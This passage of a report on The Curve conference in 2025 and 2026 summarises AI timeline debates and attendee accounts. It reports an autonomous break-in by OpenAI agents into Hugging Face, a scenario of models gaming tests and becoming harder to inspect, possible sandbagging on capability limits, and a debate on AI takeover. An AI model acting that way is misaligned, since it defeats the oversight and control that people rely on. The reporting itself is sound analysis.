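The exchanges cleared up some misunderstandings but have not brought the long-range forecasts closer together. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen pushed their median forecasts back by two to four years, to 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. But they attributed this to events and to improvements in their forecasting model, and did not credit Narayanan and Kapoor, who are now expanding *AI as Normal Technology* into a book. In a debate on the Limitless Podcast, Kokotajlo asked Narayanan to imagine spending a year on a rival scenario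 and to say when it would start to differ from *AI 2027*. An answer that gives a date would help more than another list of things they agree on.

Opinion in the wider field has meanwhile swung back and forth. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AI timelines* describes how belief in short timelines spread through the AI world in late 2024 and early 2025, after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, o1 and o3. Opinion reversed in the second half of 2025. Then, in early 2026, many experts suddenly began predicting that an intelligence explosion, a rapid runaway improvement in AI, was imminent.

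The revenue forecasts in *AI 2027* have held up well, but the sudden leap it predicts is not due until 2027, so the hardest part of the forecast is still untested. That leap depends on AI accelerating its own development, which Newman, in his essay on computing power, writes seems to have begun in 2026. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic first got ahead in the usual way for technology companies, because early success brought them investment, customers and staff, and not because of this acceleration.

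In the same essay, Newman gives a reason to doubt the straight lines. By his figures, the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, largely because chip factories could switch from other products to AI chips. He reports a common expectation that by 2030 AI will use most of the world's advanced chip manufacturing, after which capacity could not keep growing at the current rate. A shortage had already pushed up the rental price of four-year-old chips. Newman expects that by 2030 AI itself will offset some of the slowdown by improving chip designs and speeding up research. If he is right, the forecast depends even more on recursive self-improvement than it did in 2025.

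Parts of his essay were soon out of date. He wrote that Google did not seem able to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic, but by December Google's Gemini 4 was among the strongest public models.

Erdil's forecast is hard to test so soon. He estimated that national growth was three decades away from passing 5%, and a year and a half of fast technical progress is weak evidence of when it will.

In September 2026 NPR published *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide to the factions that presents the argument over AI as a contest among many camps rather than two. The joint essay reports work in progress on measures that would show early which of its futures is arriving. Lifland expects useful evidence to appear before strong AGI does, but worries that people will ignore it because no single piece will be conclusive. Newman told Lifland that he hopes to help find that evidence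 and draw attention to it.

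## The Curve in 2025 and 2026

The Curve, a conference the institute has run since 2025, is its largest effort to bring together experts who disagree. It is also where outsiders can most easily see Stinebrickner-Kauffman's work, though only to a limited extent.

### How the conference works

The Curve runs from a Friday afternoon to a Sunday evening at Lighthaven, the Berkeley venue it has used since 2024. People apply, sometimes after a friend has recommended them, and the organisers decide whom to invite. The Golden Gate Institute for AI wants participants who excel in their own field, are open to learning from others, expect AI to be transformative, and are already working to influence what happens with it. Within those limits, the organisers look for a mix of opinions, professions and kinds of influence because they think no single field has all the answers.

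The organisers of The Curve encourage attendees to skip sessions if they would rather talk to someone, and supply a roster to help them find the right person. The venue stays open all night. The sessions are mostly debates, workshops and interviews, and after most talks the speaker holds office hours to continue the discussion. For 2025, Second Thoughts invited proposals for sessions, including ones for someone else to run, and for a demo fair open to artwork as well as software.

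One track of talks is held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants share what they heard but not who said it. The organisers use the rule so that speakers can go beyond their public positions. Videos of some other sessions are posted online. Journalists apply like everyone else and normally wear a press badge, so speakers can tell when they are talking to one.

In 2026 an individual ticket cost $450 early, $600 at the regular price and $1,200 late. Institutions paid $750 to $2,000, and people who wanted to support the event could pay $2,000 to $6,000. The price included seven meals. The institute offered discounts to people who could not afford a ticket and, in rare cases, help with travel, but it has not published how many people paid less.

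Stinebrickner-Kauffman's known part in the 2025 conference is her interview with Joe Allen. The institute's advance list of speakers for 2026, which it described as incomplete, does not include her, and Newman gave the opening remarks that year. The conference has its own director, whom the website identifies only as Meghan. As chief executive, Stinebrickner-Kauffman presumably has a say in the speakers, topics and rules, but the institute has not explained who decides what.

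### October 2025

The organisers planned for 250 people, and about 350 came. Manifund, which Weinberg had helped to found, co-hosted. One of the fullest accounts is by Eli Pariser, who wrote *The Filter Bubble* and co-directs New_ Public, a nonprofit that works on online communities. Second Thoughts republished it, so the institute approved of it, though it is not a press release. Pariser found the participants friendly, thrilled and "slightly doomy".

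Nearly everyone he heard expected AI progress to speed up. A senior lab official claimed that AI wrote 90% of the code at one frontier lab and that agents were already taking over some entry-level technical jobs. Someone else warned him not to generalise from this, because the jobs were rigid and well specified and the labs know better than anyone how to fit a model to their own needs. The labs may therefore underestimate how hard automation will be elsewhere. Recursive self-improvement still seemed some way off, perhaps a few years or much longer.

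Kapoor and Kokotajlo, who disagree about that, held a session on where they agreed. Both thought the coding tasks AI can do alone might quadruple in size within a year, and AI revenue might reach $60 billion to $70 billion a year in 2026. The revenue forecast was close to the figure Newman gave the following spring.

Helen Toner, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gave a talk on why AI might stay "jagged", meaning very good at some tasks and poor at others that seem no harder. She said that developers can easily check an AI's answers on some tasks but not on others, and that often nobody can write down all the context a task requires. Some tasks involve an opponent trying to make the AI fail, and some that look purely mental, such as choosing a venue for an event, still need a body. Mowshowitz, who was there again, agreed that jaggedness could give society useful time, but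 he doubted it would give much because he did not expect AI to stay bad at anything important for long.

Buck Shlegeris, who works on controlling untrustworthy AI systems, debated the journalist Timothy B. Lee on whether superior intelligence would be enough to take over the world. Lee argued that the world is too chaotic for that, and that other, slightly less intelligent AI systems would be watching and trying to stop the attempt. Pariser found Lee's argument compelling. Mowshowitz regretted missing the debate because he had expected it to be funny and one-sided, presumably in Shlegeris's favour.

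Pariser thought that Allen appealed to the audience at Stinebrickner-Kauffman's interview partly because he talked in moral and spiritual terms, which few others at the conference did. Jack Clark of Anthropic came away from the weekend thinking that Bay Area safety researchers and people on the hard right might form a coalition, because both fear that AI could badly damage society. He wrote this in *Reflections on The Curve*, Second Thoughts' collection of short responses from attendees. Allen called the event "an incubator for ideological mutants" and admitted he enjoyed it, and he was on the speaker list again in 2026. Stinebrickner-Kauffman is a former campaigner who spent her career on the left, so her interview with Allen, an ally of Steve Bannon, is decent evidence that she takes the institute's nonpartisanship seriously.

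Clark gave the closing talk. He compared himself to a child who fears that the shapes in a dark bedroom are monsters, turns on the light, and finds that they are. The first questioner asked why, in that case, he was helping to build them. Clark answered that a company at the frontier can see the dangers first and, by publishing them, push governments to regulate. He conceded that this could soon hurt the company, because its disclosures might be used in lawsuits, and he suggested legal protection for labs that report on themselves. Pariser thought Clark was sincere but called the strategy one of the wildest ideas he had ever heard. It reminded him of founding an oil company to get the other oil companies regulated.

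Attendees often took home something smaller and more personal. In her contribution to the collection, Toner describes toasting a marshmallow while arguing with one person about whether bears can juggle and listening to another, a well-known researcher, explain why he had become more optimistic about his unconventional approach to building safe superintelligence. Alexandra Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, had come to interest people in what AI assistants will know about their users, and found that leaders on the right and left were already worried. She asked whether that would lead them to act together, and left the question open. The institute had asked only "a few" attendees to write, so it is not surprising that they liked the event.

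*Thoughts on The Curve*, published on Interconnects by Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds and promotes open models, is more mixed. Lambert thought the weekend was worthwhile, but found that many debates now took the order of events in *AI 2027* for granted, with AI automating first research engineers and then research itself, and that people argued only about the dates. He expected AI to be able to do a research engineer's whole job in three to seven years, but did not expect it to replace researchers fully within five to ten, partly because each new generation of models needs more tools and more complicated systems around it, which slows progress.

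Lambert also complained that nobody talked about how the models work or how companies train them. He had expected more interest in China's lead in open models, which anyone can download and run. Participants talked a lot about Chinese chips but much less about what people would do with them. His complaints are useful because he agreed with the organisers that AI matters enormously but still thought the participants shared too many assumptions.

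### October 2026

By the next conference, on 2 to 4 October 2026, the participants were much more frightened. That July, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (Newton, 2026) described the attack as autonomous. OpenAI investigated, announced changes to its testing and monitoring, and gave outside researchers access to information about the attack. Newton thought the law did not require OpenAI to make any of this public in such detail.

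Pariser (2026) wrote in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* that the conference was cheerful on the surface but had an undercurrent of "fear and dread bordering on panic". One lab leader said the break-in had made him substantially more worried that the labs would lose control of their systems. A lab employee compared the moment to December 2019, when something odd was happening far away and few people knew what to make of it. There had been no great breakthrough on the old problems, and there were new ones, including swarms of agents and companies that AI might run for its own ends. The institute's speaker list included people from OpenAI and Hugging Face.

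A panel on monitoring and stopping recursive self-improvement opened with a scenario for the coming year. Early in 2027, agents write most of the code at the labs and people design the experiments. By the middle of the year, agents run most of the experiments and people read summaries. By the end of the year, agents set the research agenda and do a growing share of the safety work. No one decides to hand over control at any point, but over the year the models learn to recognise and game tests, their reasoning gets harder to inspect, and human reviewers stop rejecting anything.

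Most of the people Pariser talked to seemed to accept this timetable, and thought the process would begin in earnest within three to six months. A year earlier, a similar crowd had thought recursive self-improvement was years away. The first stage is easy to imagine, since a lab official was already making a similar claim about code in 2025. The later stages are less certain, because an agent that can run an experiment may still be poor at choosing which one to run. Lambert had made roughly the same distinction. A friend of Pariser's at a major lab said the labs all had plans for keeping AI under control for the next 14 months, but nobody had a reasonable plan for after that. Fourteen months from the conference is December 2027, when the agents in the scenario are choosing their own research.

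Toner's estimate was longer, though she remarked that long timelines "aren't what they used to be". She thought developers could build a "minimum viable superintelligence", the least capable system that would deserve the name, perhaps in 5 to 10 years and without an extraordinary breakthrough. As she sketched it, the system could work with text, images, sound and other media, operate alone for long periods, and keep learning as it worked. It would be far better than any human at many things, faster at almost all of them, and able to delegate to copies of itself, which would suit governments and large companies very well. Its abilities might still be uneven. She suggested that it might never learn to braid a child's hair or teach someone a partner dance, and wondered whether that would matter.

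In 2025 Toner used jaggedness to argue that progress would be uneven, and in 2026 she argued that an uneven system could still be superintelligent. The two talks are compatible, but the second uses a less demanding definition of superintelligence than the usual one. A forecaster who used the usual definition could agree with Toner about the technology and still predict a later date for superintelligence. Pariser reports that many people at the conference expected it sooner than Toner did.

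### Slowing down and capping intelligence

If the panel's timetable was roughly right, the next question was whether anyone could slow AI development down. The idea of doing so had become respectable over the summer. More than 1,300 employees and leaders at the top labs had signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for the same thing. Ro Khanna, the congressman for Silicon Valley, took part in one of the sessions.

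Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, reported that several speakers went further, saying it may be necessary to limit how intelligent a future system is allowed to become. A strict limit would amount to a ban on superintelligence. Newton thought limiting intelligence was the most striking idea of the conference and was surprised by how much the speakers seemed to agree on it. He attributed the new urgency to the break-in and to recent posts in which OpenAI and Anthropic described their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

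The speakers gave few details, so Newton looked for clues in what AI executives had said elsewhere. Amodei had called for a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Other possible measures include restricting the use of frontier models in AI research, limiting a system's computing power or the number of copies it can run, and forbidding companies to release models above some level of ability. A lab could obey a speed limit and still reach superintelligence later, whereas a cap would stop it from getting there.

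A cap also needs a measure of intelligence, and the other sessions give reasons to doubt that a good one exists. If abilities are jagged, a model could stay under the limit on average and still be dangerously good at one thing, such as hacking. If models recognise tests, they could score below their real ability. A limit on computing power or copies avoids this problem, because an inspector can count chips without knowing how clever the system is. However, better algorithms would gradually let a lab do more with the same number of chips.

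Enforcing such a limit would be harder still. Newton pointed out that no single lab or country can impose one, that the means to enforce one do not exist, and that the American government actively opposes the idea. Easier steps were available, such as placing outside evaluators inside the labs, which Anthropic had adopted and OpenAI had promised, or waiving competition law so that companies could cooperate on safety. But the speakers seemed to think that nothing proposed so far, including an accord that AI leaders had signed with President Trump the week before, was enough.

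Newton heard all this under the Chatham House Rule, so he could not name the speakers. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a call to cap intelligence came from the head of a frontier lab, which would be news, or from a longtime safety campaigner, which would be almost routine. Newton's search for clues in executives' remarks hints that some of the speakers were executives. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, would have had every reason to name the speakers if he could. The rule may well be why they said it at all, and it also means that none of them has to defend the idea in public or explain how it would work.

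### How wide is the range?

In 2024 Newton and Mowshowitz had both noted the absence of accelerationists. The 2026 list came closer to including them, with Matt Perault, head of AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen was helping to launch a $100 million political fund against AI regulation when Second Thoughts published Pariser's first account. The list also had Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs; April Verrett, president of the service workers' union SEIU; the head of the AFL-CIO's technology institute; and Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists most worried about AI. On its own site, the Golden Gate Institute for AI advertised Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI.

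The range of views is narrower on how much AI will change the world. At the 2025 conference, participants could use pins to place AI on a chart that ranked technologies by importance. Electricity and the internet were at level 8, agriculture and fire at 9, and the rise of the human species at 10. Mowshowitz counted dozens of pins, most of them around 10 and only one as low as 8. The person who had set up the chart later commented that the pin at 8 was an example to show people how it worked. So nobody had voted for level 8, where Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably place AI, since they compare it to electricity and the internet.

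The Golden Gate Institute for AI lists the sceptics Kapoor, Lee and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of companies' claims about language models, among its past participants. But inviting a few sceptics does not make up for a rule that asks everybody to expect a transformation. The organisers have never given a reason for the rule. The reason is probably practical, since the conference is about how to get the best outcomes from transformative AI, and people who reject the premise would spend the weekend arguing about that instead. The rule is sensible for a planning meeting, but it makes the conference a worse place to find out whether the plans are needed. Legislators who attend should know that the organisers settled that question in advance.

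The freedom to skip sessions also makes it easy for attendees to avoid people they disagree with. In 2025 Mowshowitz skipped most of the talks on economics, privacy and democracy because he thought the speakers were implicitly assuming that AI would soon stop improving. He may have been right, but these were the people whose assumptions differed most from his.

The conference has few documented results. The joint essay by the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams drew on conversations at The Curve and elsewhere. No law, company policy or research project is known to have started there, though some may have. Mowshowitz, for example, went to a session on the European Union's code of practice for frontier AI and later told people involved in the code that companies might ignore it when it became inconvenient, because the penalties were too weak. He also suggested improvements. If anyone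 in Brussels acted on them, there would probably be no record of their source.

Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, described the most concrete prospect of a result. She wrote in Second Thoughts that after her 2025 talk, people at AI companies and in civil society shared dozens of ideas with her for protecting students, many of them new to her union. She hoped to include some in the union's training for members. Neither she nor the institute has announced that the training has changed.
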